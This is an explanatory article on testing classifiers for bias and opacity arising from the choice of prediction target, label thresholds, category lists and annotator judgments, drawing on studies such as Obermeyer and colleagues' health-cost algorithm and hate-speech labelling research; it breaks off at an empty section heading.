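# Testing classifiers for bias and opacity caused by training data and labels

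## What are training examples, class labels, bias and opacity?

A classifier is a model that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter sorts messages into "spam" and "not spam"; a recruitment tool may sort applicants into "recommend" and "do not recommend". Banks use classifiers to decide on loans, hospitals to read scans, and police forces to pick out suspects. Developers collect past cases, label each with the answer they regard as correct, and let a learning algorithm find a rule that reproduces those answers, rather than writing the rule themselves. If the answers were unfair to some group of people, or if the past cases left that group out, the rule can be unfair too, and it may be hard to tell why from the model alone. Testing for bias and opacity means looking for such faults in the data and in the classifier's output, preferably before the classifier is used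 to make decisions about people.

### Learning from labelled examples

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, explains these terms using a spam filter. People read a large number of messages and mark each one as spam or not. Each marked message is a training example, which consists of the message's features (the phrases it contains, the address it came from) and a label. The target variable is what the developers want to predict, here whether a message is spam. The class labels are the categories into which they divide the target variable, here spam and not spam. "Class label" can also mean the category recorded for a particular example.

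In many classifiers, the model is a formula with adjustable numbers that turns an example's features into a score, usually between 0 and 1. The learning algorithm compares the score with the label, its only standard of correctness, and adjusts the numbers slightly to bring the score closer to the label. It goes through the whole training set this way many times. A threshold, often 0.5, then converts scores into classes.

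A model with enough adjustable numbers can memorise its training examples, so developers judge it on examples they kept out of training. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, for example, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) use 80% of most of their datasets for training, 10% for choosing between versions of the model (the validation set), and 10% for the final test. A good test score is evidence that the patterns the model found also hold in new examples from the same source.

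A good score on test data from the same source as the training data is no evidence that the source was sound. In the 1980s, a British medical school built a program to sort its applications, using admission files from earlier years as training data. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, as the earlier selectors apparently had. Zuiderveen Borgesius quotes a medical journal's verdict that it was "not introducing new bias but merely reflecting that already in the system". If the school had held back some of those files as a test set, the same selectors would have decided those cases too, so a program that marked women down would have scored better for doing so. If a group is missing from the source, it is also missing from the test set, and the score cannot measure how the classifier treats its members.

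Researchers can avoid this problem because they know where they introduced the fault. Ceccon and colleagues removed members of disadvantaged groups from the training and validation sets, or flipped their labels, and left the test set unchanged so that the damage would show. A practitioner with one dataset of unknown quality has no such clean portion to test on. The same team reproduced that situation when they studied methods for detecting bias, drawing both the training and test sets from the flawed data. Their "unbiased" test sets are unbiased only in the sense that they are random samples of the original benchmark, and they retain any faults the benchmark already had.

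### What people mean by bias

In statistics, bias is a systematic difference between an estimate and the true value. A credit model that overstates everyone's risk of default by five percentage points is biased in this sense, though it may treat all groups alike. Bias can also mean a learning procedure's tendency to favour some conclusions over others. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) recounts the argument that a procedure cannot generalise beyond its training data without some bias of this kind.

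Discussions of fairness are about groups, usually groups that share a protected attribute, which is a characteristic such as sex, race or age that makes unequal treatment legally or morally suspect. The word "bias" is ambiguous in these discussions too. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 415 papers in *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks* and found researchers using the word for two different faults, often citing one as the motive for work on the other. It can mean that a model performs worse for one group, as when face recognition makes more mistakes with women, or that its predictions depend on the group, as when a model approves more loans for men.

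The faults can occur separately, as Li and colleagues showed with artificial datasets. In one, most of the training data came from a single group, and the correct boundary between classes differed between the groups. The classifier learned the majority's boundary. It gave positive predictions to 33.3% of each group, so its predictions were independent of group, but it was right for 100% of the majority and only 65% of the minority. In the other dataset, the classifier was 86% accurate for both groups but gave positive predictions to 36% of one and 65% of the other. Detecting both faults therefore requires checking both accuracy and the share of positive predictions in each group.

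Neither fault is in itself unlawful discrimination. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of discrimination under European Union law. Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on a protected ground. Indirect discrimination means that an apparently neutral practice puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, without objective justification. A statistical gap between groups does not by itself establish whether either has occurred, but it may support a presumption of discrimination, which shifts the burden of proof to the organisation that made the decision. Some gaps are appropriate. For example, a classifier should not diagnose an illness equally often in men and women if one sex has it more often. Testing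 before deployment is legally useful because indirect discrimination includes disadvantage that a practice would cause, even if it has not yet harmed anyone.

### Measuring differences between groups

Take a recruitment classifier that accepts or rejects applicants. Write Y = 1 for an applicant whose recorded label is "suitable" and Y = 0 for the rest, Ŷ = 1 for an applicant whom the classifier accepts, and G for the applicant's group. Four rates describe what happens in a group g:

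- Selection rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g): the share of the group that the classifier accepts.
- True positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = g): the share of the group's suitable applicants that it accepts.
- False positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = g): the share of the group's unsuitable applicants that it accepts.
- Precision, P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = g): the share of the group's accepted applicants who are suitable.

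The demographic parity difference is the selection rate of one group minus that of the other. The equal opportunity difference is the true positive rate of one group minus that of the other. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, and more of them are suitable in group A than in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 50 | 30 |
| Suitable and accepted | 40 | 24 |
| Unsuitable and accepted | 10 | 14 |
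| True positive rate | 40/50 = 0.80 | 24/30 = 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 10/50 = 0.20 | 14/70 = 0.20 |
| Selection rate | 50/100 = 0.50 | 38/100 = 0.38 |
| Precision | 40/50 = 0.80 | 24/38 = 0.63 |

The equal opportunity difference is zero, so a suitable applicant has the same chance of being accepted in either group. The demographic parity difference is 0.12. More than a third of the people the classifier accepts from group B are unsuitable, compared with a fifth from group A.

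All of this follows from the share of suitable people in each group, the base rate. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, write out the identity behind it:

selection rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

For group A that gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50, and for group B 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. Because the error rates are equal and the base rates differ, this classifier could not have had equal selection rates. Raising group B's selection rate to 50% would lower precision. The employer would have to accept twelve more applicants from that group, of whom at most six can be suitable, so precision in group B would fall to 0.60 at best. A theorem about fairness measures confirms that this conflict is general.

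Equal selection rates guarantee very little about errors. Rivas and Frank construct the extreme case, in which half of each group is suitable and the classifier accepts exactly the suitable people in one group and exactly the unsuitable people in the other. Both selection rates are 50%, so the demographic parity difference is zero, but the equal opportunity difference is 1, the maximum.

A milder version appeared in their experiments on Adult Income, a benchmark for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained a small neural network with and without a constraint that pulled the average scores of men and women closer together. Both versions were also trained against deliberately altered inputs. On ordinary test data, the constraint cut the demographic parity difference from 18.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the equal opportunity difference went from 8.7 points in favour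 of men to 8.7 points in favour of women. These are averages over three runs that varied by about five points, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the average equal opportunity difference changed sign as the constraint tightened in every combination of model and attack strength they tried. Many researchers publish only the absolute size of each gap, as *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) does. Reported that way, the equal opportunity gap here would have appeared unchanged.

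True positive rate, false positive rate and precision are all calculated as if the recorded labels were correct, so they can mislead when the labels are in doubt. In the table, suppose that 20 of the 70 group B applicants recorded as unsuitable were in fact suitable, but the people who assigned the labels had marked them down. Suppose also that the classifier learned from similar labels and accepts 4 of those 20, the same rate at which it accepts the other applicants recorded as unsuitable. Group B then has 50 suitable applicants, of whom the classifier accepts 28. Its real true positive rate for group B is 0.56, against 0.80 for group A, but the equal opportunity difference calculated from the recorded labels is still zero.

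Grazioso and colleagues point out that a classifier that reproduces the recorded labels perfectly always passes a test of equal error rates, however biased the labels are. They consider the demographic parity difference suitable when the labels are unreliable, because it doesn't use them. However, it can't be used to distinguish biased labels from a real difference between the groups. In the example, it is 0.12 in both cases.

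### What people mean by opacity

An opaque system is one that people cannot understand well enough to explain or check its decisions. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, treats opacity as a relation between a system and a person, so it depends on who is trying to understand the system. A customer may be unable to learn why a bank refused a loan, although the bank could find out. Müller calls this shallow opacity. If the bank uses a neural network, its own analysts may not know either, which is the usual "black box". He calls it deep opacity when no expert could find out even with the best efforts.

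What the person does not know matters just as much for testing. In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan distinguishes internal from external opacity. Internal opacity is not knowing how the model gets from its inputs to its output. External opacity is not knowing how the model's data and inferences connect to the thing in the world they are supposed to be about.

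Her best example compares two image classifiers. One detects melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs of moles, and the other purports to detect sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Both are deep neural networks, trained in roughly the same way, and their inner workings are about equally obscure. But doctors have good independent evidence that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, while the supposed link between faces and orientation is scientifically controversial. The reason to trust one classifier more than the other therefore comes from evidence outside the models.

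The external problem is easier to see in labels and group records. Sullivan discusses a study of racial bias in American police stops that used records of each driver's race as perceived by the officer who made the stop. Perceived race is not the same as the race a driver would report, and the researchers warned that using it may introduce errors. Inspecting a model's arithmetic would not reveal the difference. Sullivan is writing about scientific explanation, but a recruiter has much the same problem if nobody can say whether "suitable" in the training data meant good work, punctuality or being liked by a manager.

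A simple model is not always transparent. In *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, Facchini and Termine give the example of a biologist who wants to know how mutations lead to a disease. Anyone can read a decision tree branch by branch, but it may not help her any more than a neural network would, because neither describes the mechanism. They also count the training data as a separate possible source of opacity, since a company may withhold it, or it may be too large and varied for anyone to check.

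What a label means depends on decisions people made before training. They chose what to predict, such as sales or punctuality as the measure of a good employee. They assigned the labels, or instructed the people or models that did. They also decided which cases went into the dataset, and so which people it left out. Legal scholarship on unintended discrimination by algorithms, from Barocas and Selbst onwards, starts from these kinds of choices. The effect of each choice depends on the others. Careful labelling does not correct a badly chosen target, and adding examples from a neglected group may harm its members if the labels on those examples are wrong.

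## How does the choice of what to predict create bias?

A classifier needs a recorded target variable, but organisations often have no record of what they care about. An employer wants good employees and a hospital wants to find the patients who most need help, but their databases don't record "good" or "need". Developers therefore predict a recorded quantity instead, called a proxy target. If the proxy follows the real quantity less closely for one group than for another, a classifier can predict the proxy accurately and still treat that group worse.

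### What counts as a good employee?

In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, an essay on American employment law, Barocas and Selbst (2014 draft, final version 2016) argue that discrimination can enter as early as the choice of what to predict. An employer cannot have an algorithm look for good employees without defining "good" in measurable terms. The 2014 draft gives higher sales, shorter production time and longer tenure as examples. To get class labels, the employer also needs a cut-off, such as the monthly sales above which an employee counts as good. Each of these definitions covers only part of what "good" could mean. The employer could try to cover more by predicting annual review grades, but the classifier would then reproduce any inconsistency in the reviewers' grading.

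Reasonable people will disagree about how to define what a classifier should predict, and each definition may affect protected groups to a different degree. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) told the US regulator of employment discrimination that designers must therefore consider the likely effect on these groups from the start to have any chance of avoiding it.

Zuiderveen Borgesius uses punctuality as an example. Suppose a company defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. Suppose also that people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, so traffic jams and unreliable public transport make them late more often. The definition puts them at a disadvantage, even if they outperform their colleagues in other respects. Every label may still match the timesheets, because the disadvantage comes from the decision to judge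 employees by punctuality.

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe three ways in which a target can disadvantage a group. The quality being predicted may be unevenly distributed across groups, as punctuality is in this example. The records may be less accurate for one group, as when developers use arrests as a measure of crime. Or the available features may predict the target less well for one group, so the classifier makes more errors about its members. Developers can detect an uneven distribution by comparing selection rates across groups, and weaker prediction by comparing error rates. Inaccurate records are harder to find because the test labels usually contain the same inaccuracies.

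Some targets are objectionable even though developers can measure and predict them well. Passi and Barocas discuss universities that predict how large a discount would persuade each applicant to enrol. A $20,000 scholarship would cover one poor student's tuition for a year. Split into four scholarships of $5,000, it could attract four wealthier students who each pay the remaining $15,000 a year, bringing in $240,000 over four years. A more accurate model would only make the university better at moving aid from poorer students to richer ones. To admit the most diverse intake that could reach a given graduation rate, the university would have to predict something else. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2016), a set of lecture slides, makes a similar point about the "ideal customer", who could be the person most likely to click on an advertisement, buy something or stay with the company, or the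 one who brings in the most profit.

### Predicting health costs in place of health needs

The best-known case of a bad proxy target is a commercial algorithm whose scores helped American health systems choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complex health needs. By industry estimates, health systems apply similar tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied the algorithm with access to its inputs, its scores and the patients' later medical records, which outside researchers rarely get.

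The sample consisted of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital used two cut-offs to turn the scores into classes. It automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. It did not use race as an input, but Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory tests and other clinical measurements also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

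The score predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. A tester who compared the scores with costs, the target the developers had chosen, would have found almost nothing wrong.

The bias arose because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the difficulty poor patients have getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system among Black patients, and the way doctors perceive them. Comparing average costs alone would not have revealed this gap, because Black patients in the sample had more illnesses and so cost more overall ($8,442 against $7,540).

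To estimate the effect on selection, the team simulated an algorithm without the gap in health. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. Black patients made up 17.7% of those automatically identified for the programme before the replacements and 46.5% after. The 46.5% figure depends on knowing how ill each patient turned out to be, so it doesn't show what a retrained algorithm would achieve.

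The doctors' review did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random enrolment at the same rate within each score band would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band would have given 26.9%.

### Where the cut-off goes

When the target is a number, developers must choose the cutoffs between classes. That choice can matter a great deal, as the $50,000 income threshold in the Adult Income benchmark shows. Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker donated the dataset to a public repository in 1996, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). More than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness had used it by the time *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) examined the threshold.

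The $50,000 threshold between the two income classes was high for 1994, when the median income was $26,000. It was the 76th percentile for the whole population, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women, so a classifier that put everybody in the lower class would be right about roughly 88% of Black people and 89% of women. A standard model was right about 91.4% of Black people, 92.7% of women and 85% of everyone. It appears to work better for the two disadvantaged groups, but much of its accuracy for them comes from how few of their members are in the upper class.

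Ding and colleagues reconstructed the dataset from the original survey, which recorded actual incomes, and retrained the model with thresholds from $6,000 to $70,000. Its accuracy, demographic parity difference and equal opportunity difference all varied substantially with the threshold. Equalising selection rates reduced accuracy much more near $25,000 than near $50,000. *FETA* (2022), a study of methods for training fair neural networks, interpreted these results as showing that unfairness was worst around $30,000, so it used that threshold. The experiments by Rivas and Frank described earlier used $50,000, so the gaps they found between men and women may not hold at other thresholds.

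Some of this follows from arithmetic. A perfect classifier's selection rate in each group equals the base rate, here the share of the group above the threshold. For a threshold t and groups A and B, the demographic parity difference is then

D(t) = P(income > t | A) − P(income > t | B).

Almost everyone is above a very low t and almost no one is above a very high t, so D is close to zero at both extremes, though it may be large in between. A developer can therefore make the difference look small by choosing an extreme threshold, without making the model any fairer.

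Testers should look at both the difference between two groups' selection rates and the ratio of those rates, because a higher threshold can shrink the difference while making the ratio more unequal. Suppose 50% of group A and 35% of group B are above a low threshold. The difference is 15 percentage points and the ratio is 0.70. If 10% and 4% are above a higher threshold, the difference falls to 6 points and the ratio falls to 0.40, so members of group B are now less than half as likely to be selected as members of group A.

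They also need the original numbers. The public Adult file recorded income only as one of two classes, so Ding and colleagues first had to find out which survey the data came from and match the file's columns to more than 400 candidate variables. A developer who keeps the income, sales or test score behind each label can try another threshold in minutes.

### Which categories exist

For many targets, developers draw up a list of classes with no natural order. ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs that became a standard training set for image classifiers, took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words. As a result, its "person" branch included categories such as "kleptomaniac" and "loser". A photograph rarely contains any evidence that someone is a kleptomaniac, so a classifier trained on this category can only learn which faces, clothes and settings appeared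 in the photographs given that label. In 2019 the researchers who maintain ImageNet announced that they would remove more than half of its roughly 2,800 person categories as offensive or sensitive. More careful annotators could not have fixed a category like "kleptomaniac", though annotator errors are also a serious problem.

A list of classes can also be too short. If a classifier's only classes are "male" and "female", it has no correct output for a person who is neither. When the test labels use the same two classes, the classifier's answer for such a person counts as correct whenever it matches the annotator's label, so the classifier could score 100% and still be wrong about every non-binary person in the test set. The version of Adult in *FETA* records sex in two categories and race in five, so researchers cannot use it to compare results for any group outside those categories.

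Before collecting any labels, developers can check whether anything in the input could justify assigning each class, and whether some people who encounter the system will fit none of the classes. If they find either problem, they can add a class, allow the answer "cannot tell" or abandon the target.

### Does the target measure the right thing?

Social scientists have long had to measure things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence or teacher quality. They call such a quantity a construct, and a measure has construct validity to the extent that it captures the construct. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applied this idea to algorithms. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) lists the seven components of validity in their framework, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a study of language models as judges, defines several of them. The table applies the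 components to health cost as a measure of health need, using the findings of Obermeyer and colleagues.

| Component | Question | Health cost as a measure of need |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Does the measure look plausible? | Yes. Sicker patients usually cost more. |
| Content validity | Does it cover all relevant aspects of the construct? | No. It leaves out care that patients needed but did not get. |
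| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other measures of the construct? | On average, but at equal scores Black patients have more chronic conditions. |
| Discriminant validity | What else does it capture? | Access to care and the way doctors treat patients. |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict relevant outcomes? | Broadly. Patients with higher scores have more illnesses. |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it fit what is known about the construct? | Not always. Poor access to care can make people sicker while lowering their costs. |
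| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Healthier White patients get places ahead of sicker Black patients. |

Cost seems a sensible target and works well on average, which are the two things developers are most likely to check. The bias appears when they compare groups. Whether cost is a valid target also depends on how the prediction is used. It is an excellent target for an insurer setting next year's budget, but the same model is biased when a hospital uses it to decide who needs a nurse.

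*The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) recommends drawing a causal model, a diagram in which arrows connect each quantity to the quantities it affects. In the health example, need and access to care each have an arrow to cost, and ethnicity has an arrow to access. The developers had records of cost but not of access, and they took low cost to mean low need.

A simplified formula shows the effect. Let N be a patient's need, k the cost of full care for one unit of need, and a the share of needed care that patients in a group actually receive. Then

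cost = a × k × N.

Suppose each unit of need costs $5,000 to treat, and a programme admits patients whose predicted cost is at least $30,000. If patients in group A receive all the care they need, they qualify with 6 units of need. If patients in group B receive only 75% of the care they need, each unit produces $3,750 in costs, and they qualify with 8. Better data or a better learning algorithm would only reproduce this difference more exactly, because the cost being predicted depends on how much of the needed care patients receive. As Obermeyer and colleagues put it, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health". Removing race from the inputs doesn't solve the problem, since the earlier claims already reflect the lower spending.

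Decisions can also distort a target. If the care programme makes its patients healthier, they will look in later records as if they never needed it, and a model trained on those records will learn to pass over similar people. Obermeyer and colleagues ran separate checks to rule out a large effect of this kind before using later health to judge the scores.

### Comparing candidate targets

Developers can test the choice of target by training a model to predict each reasonable candidate and comparing whom the models select. Obermeyer and colleagues did this with three targets: total cost, avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) and the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. They trained all three models in the same way on two-thirds of the data, without race as an input, and tested them on the rest. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile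 of each model's scores, roughly the top 3%.

| Target used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model is best at finding the quantity it was trained on, so developers can't choose a target by picking the most accurate model. They would first have to decide which target to measure accuracy against. Care management programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, so the avoidable costs column gives a sensible outside measure of the other two models. By that measure, the models trained on total cost and on chronic conditions are almost equal, at 18.7% and 18.2%, but the chronic-conditions model selects nearly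 twice the share of Black patients. The standard errors on those shares are about 0.3 percentage points, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

An employer could do the same by training separate models to predict sales, tenure, punctuality and supervisors' ratings. The training cases, features, learning algorithm and number of people selected should stay the same, so that only the target differs. For each model, the employer would calculate every group's selection rate and see how well the selected people do on the other targets. It would also compare people from different groups who have the same score, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. If one group does consistently better on the other targets at equal scores, the model's target probably understates that group's merit. For a target with a cut-off, the employer would need to repeat the test at several cut-offs.

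Some candidate targets will not be predictable enough to use. Ding and colleagues built new benchmark tasks from census surveys, one of which was to predict whether young adults still lived at the same address as a year earlier. The best model was right 75.7% of the time, but giving everyone the same answer would have been right 73.6% of the time. For income, the figures were 79.7% and 63.1%. A classifier would be a poor way for an employer to select for a quality that its data barely predict, even though the employer might have good reasons to care about that quality.

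If two targets select different people, that doesn't prove either is wrong. Punctuality matters more in a train driver than in a programmer, so an employer hiring drivers may be able to defend predicting it even if that lowers one group's selection rate. However, Passi and Barocas point out that if another target serves the purpose at least as well and disadvantages the group less, the disadvantage is avoidable. A developer could also abuse the comparison by trying targets until one produces balanced selection rates, whether or not it has much to do with the job. Writing down the candidate targets and the reasons for each before training would make this harder.

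The health algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients in its own national data. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, without changing the inputs or training process. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758. Some of that improvement is unsurprising, since they measured the disparity in health and had added health to the target. Still, the result shows that changing the label alone can remove most of a large disparity.

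### When no one has measured the real quantity

This test requires a record of something closer to the real quantity, and often no such record exists. An employer that has only attendance records cannot learn from them that attendance is a poor measure of good work.

Even the health study had this problem to some extent. Its count of chronic conditions relies on diagnoses, which people get by seeing doctors. Black patients in the sample had fewer outpatient visits a year than White patients (4.31 against 4.94) despite being sicker, so their records may be missing more illnesses. If so, the real gap in health was larger than the measured one. The programme's purpose is also to help the patients who would benefit most, which is not quite the same as selecting the sickest. Health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, but checking this would take evidence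 of how similar patients fare with and without the programme.

One remedy is to measure the real quantity in a small random sample. A hospital could examine a few hundred patients regardless of their scores, and an employer could give a few hundred employees a carefully designed work test. Comparing the results with the proxy, group by group, would show whether the proxy understates the real quantity for one group. The sample has to include people whom the current system would reject, because the proxy may have underrated them.

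Where even that is too expensive, developers can compare several imperfect proxies whose errors have different causes. For example, blood test results don't depend on what a hospital charged, so they are a useful check on costs as a proxy for health. If two proxies disagree about one group, that suggests at least one is biased. If they agree, that is weaker evidence that both are sound, because they may share a fault. Bills and blood tests, for instance, both miss people who never come to the clinic.

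Kusner and Loftus suggest a sensitivity analysis, which means stating what is unknown and checking how much the result depends on it. In the formula above, suppose no one knows what share of needed care group B receives. If the share is 90%, members of group B qualify for the programme at 6.7 units of need, compared with 6 for group A. At 75% they qualify at 8 units, and at 60% they qualify at 10. Any share below 100% disadvantages group B, so the developers can be fairly sure of the direction of the bias before they know its size. If only an implausible share would produce a serious disadvantage, they have some reason to keep the proxy.

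Analysts can't determine which values are plausible from the data alone, since many causal models are compatible with the same dataset, so they need other evidence. For access to care, Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors. Patients with Black doctors took up more of the recommended preventive care. Sometimes the causal diagram itself is a reason to stop. Kusner and Loftus regard it as a red flag when a characteristic such as ethnicity influences nearly every piece of information in the model, because no available target would then be free of its influence.

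## How do the people and models who assign labels introduce bias?

After developers choose a target and its classes, each example needs a label. Sometimes existing records supply it, as hospital bills do for health costs. Other targets, such as whether a comment is toxic, require judgment from annotators, who may be people or models. Developers usually write a guideline, show each example to several annotators, and combine their answers into a single label, which they call the "ground truth". Any of these steps can produce label bias, which means label errors that systematically disfavor one group. Much of the evidence comes from datasets of toxic language, which developers use to train classifiers that filter comments on online platforms.

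### What the guideline asks

The wording of a question can change the labels a great deal. In a pilot for *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) asked annotators one overall question about hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. Agreement was poor, at 0.18 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. They then split the question in two, asking whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and, if so, whether it portrays these groups negatively. A comment counted as hostile only if both answers were yes, and agreement became moderate.

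The team also had a language model, GPT-5.2, label 25,974 comments twice, once with each version. It marked 30.2% as hostile with the single question and 21.8% with the two questions, a net difference of 2,196 comments. A vague question leaves annotators to decide for themselves where criticism of a policy becomes hostility to a group, and they may decide differently depending on who is speaking or who the comment is about.

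### How annotators read a dialect

In the classic study, *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two widely used sets of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. They estimated how likely each tweet was to be in African American English, a dialect with its own grammar that many, but not all, African Americans use. This likelihood correlated with the label "offensive" in the smaller dataset (0.42) and with the label "abusive" in the larger one (0.35). The correlations don't prove that the annotators were at fault, since the smaller dataset's creators had found their tweets by searching for terms from a hate speech database.

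Classifiers trained on these labels learned the association. Among tweets that the smaller dataset did not label offensive, the classifier marked 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, against 9.0% of those in "White-aligned English" (the study's term). Yet its overall accuracy was higher for African American English, at 94.3% against 87.5%. Both can be true only if nearly all the test tweets in African American English were labelled offensive. The classifier's total error rate on these tweets was 5.7%, so at most about 12% of them (0.057 / 0.463) can have had any other label. Like all error rates calculated from recorded labels, these don't count harmless tweets that both the annotators and the classifier marked offensive. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same tendency in classifiers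 trained on five sets of Twitter data.

Sap's team ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets to test whether annotators' ignorance of the dialect was part of the cause. One group of workers saw only the text, a second also saw the tweet's dialect, and the team encouraged a third to consider the author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

| What annotators knew | Could be offensive to anyone | Offensive to you |
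|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Text and dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Text and author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the first row are statistically significant except the effect of dialect on "offensive to you". The extra information therefore changed how people judged identical text. It is less certain that the lower figures are correct. The study acknowledges that some workers may have been trying not to seem prejudiced. Also, 75% of the workers were White, so their answers are weak evidence of how speakers of the dialect would have labelled the tweets.

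Current safety filters still react to dialect, though not always in the same direction. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested filters on 4,616 image requests rewritten in five dialects of English. One open-source filter wrongly blocked 15.6% of harmless requests in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English, but only about 8% in Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation service instead missed more harmful requests in dialect, catching 30.0% in standard English and 26.9% of the same requests in African American English. Retraining the open-source filter on equal numbers of examples from each dialect removed its bias, so a dialect gap in a classifier may come from the choice of training examples rather than from biased labels.

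### What annotators believe

People who know a dialect equally well may still disagree about what is toxic. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. Those who scored higher on a measure of racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists, rated anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57). More conservative annotators also tended to rate posts in African American English as more toxic. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post as in an ordinary labelling project, and racist beliefs were again associated with lower ratings of anti-Black posts.

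Race made less difference than beliefs did. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and White participants 3.59. An employer who balances annotators only by race and gender may therefore still recruit mostly people with similar beliefs. The team also compared the ratings with scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier from a Google subsidiary. On anti-Black posts, its scores were closer to the ratings of annotators with more racist beliefs.

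Labels also depend on whether the annotator belongs to the group under discussion. *ModelCitizens* (2025) found that outsiders rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. A platform that relied on outsiders' labels could therefore delete posts that the people it means to protect consider harmless.

### Majority voting

Developers usually settle disagreements between annotators by majority vote. Suppose three annotators who don't know African American English mark a comment in the dialect as toxic, and two who speak it mark the comment as not toxic, as other speakers would. The dataset often records only "toxic", so nobody who trains on it can distinguish this comment from one that all five annotators found toxic. If the same split occurs on a thousand comments, the two speakers' votes don't change any of the labels, even though they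 make up 40% of the total.

Hiring more annotators makes this worse. Suppose 75% of the pool don't know the dialect and would mark such comments toxic, while the other 25% would not. The first group would have a majority about 90% of the time among five annotators drawn at random, and more than 99% of the time among 25. Majority voting works well when there is one right answer and annotators make independent, careless mistakes, because those mistakes tend to cancel. When most of the pool shares a mistake, voting makes that mistake more likely to become the label.

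*The Consensus Trap*, a 2026 review, cites evidence that changing the members of an annotator "jury" alters 14% of toxicity decisions. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) found that in many datasets, a significant proportion of annotators agreed only weakly with the majority label, with agreement scores between 0 and 0.4. These scores could vary significantly between social groups. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that most demographic groups considered some material unsafe that was labeled safe by majority vote.

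*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that annotators who disagreed about whether a post was "hateful" or "offensive" mostly pointed to the same words and disagreed about how bad they were. The study used HateXplain, a dataset in which annotators highlighted the words that justified their labels. For posts on the border between the two labels, it divided the number of words that both annotators in a pair had highlighted by the number that either had. The average was 0.586 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same one. If the annotators outvoted under majority voting had simply been careless, they should have highlighted different words from the others.

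### Keeping every label

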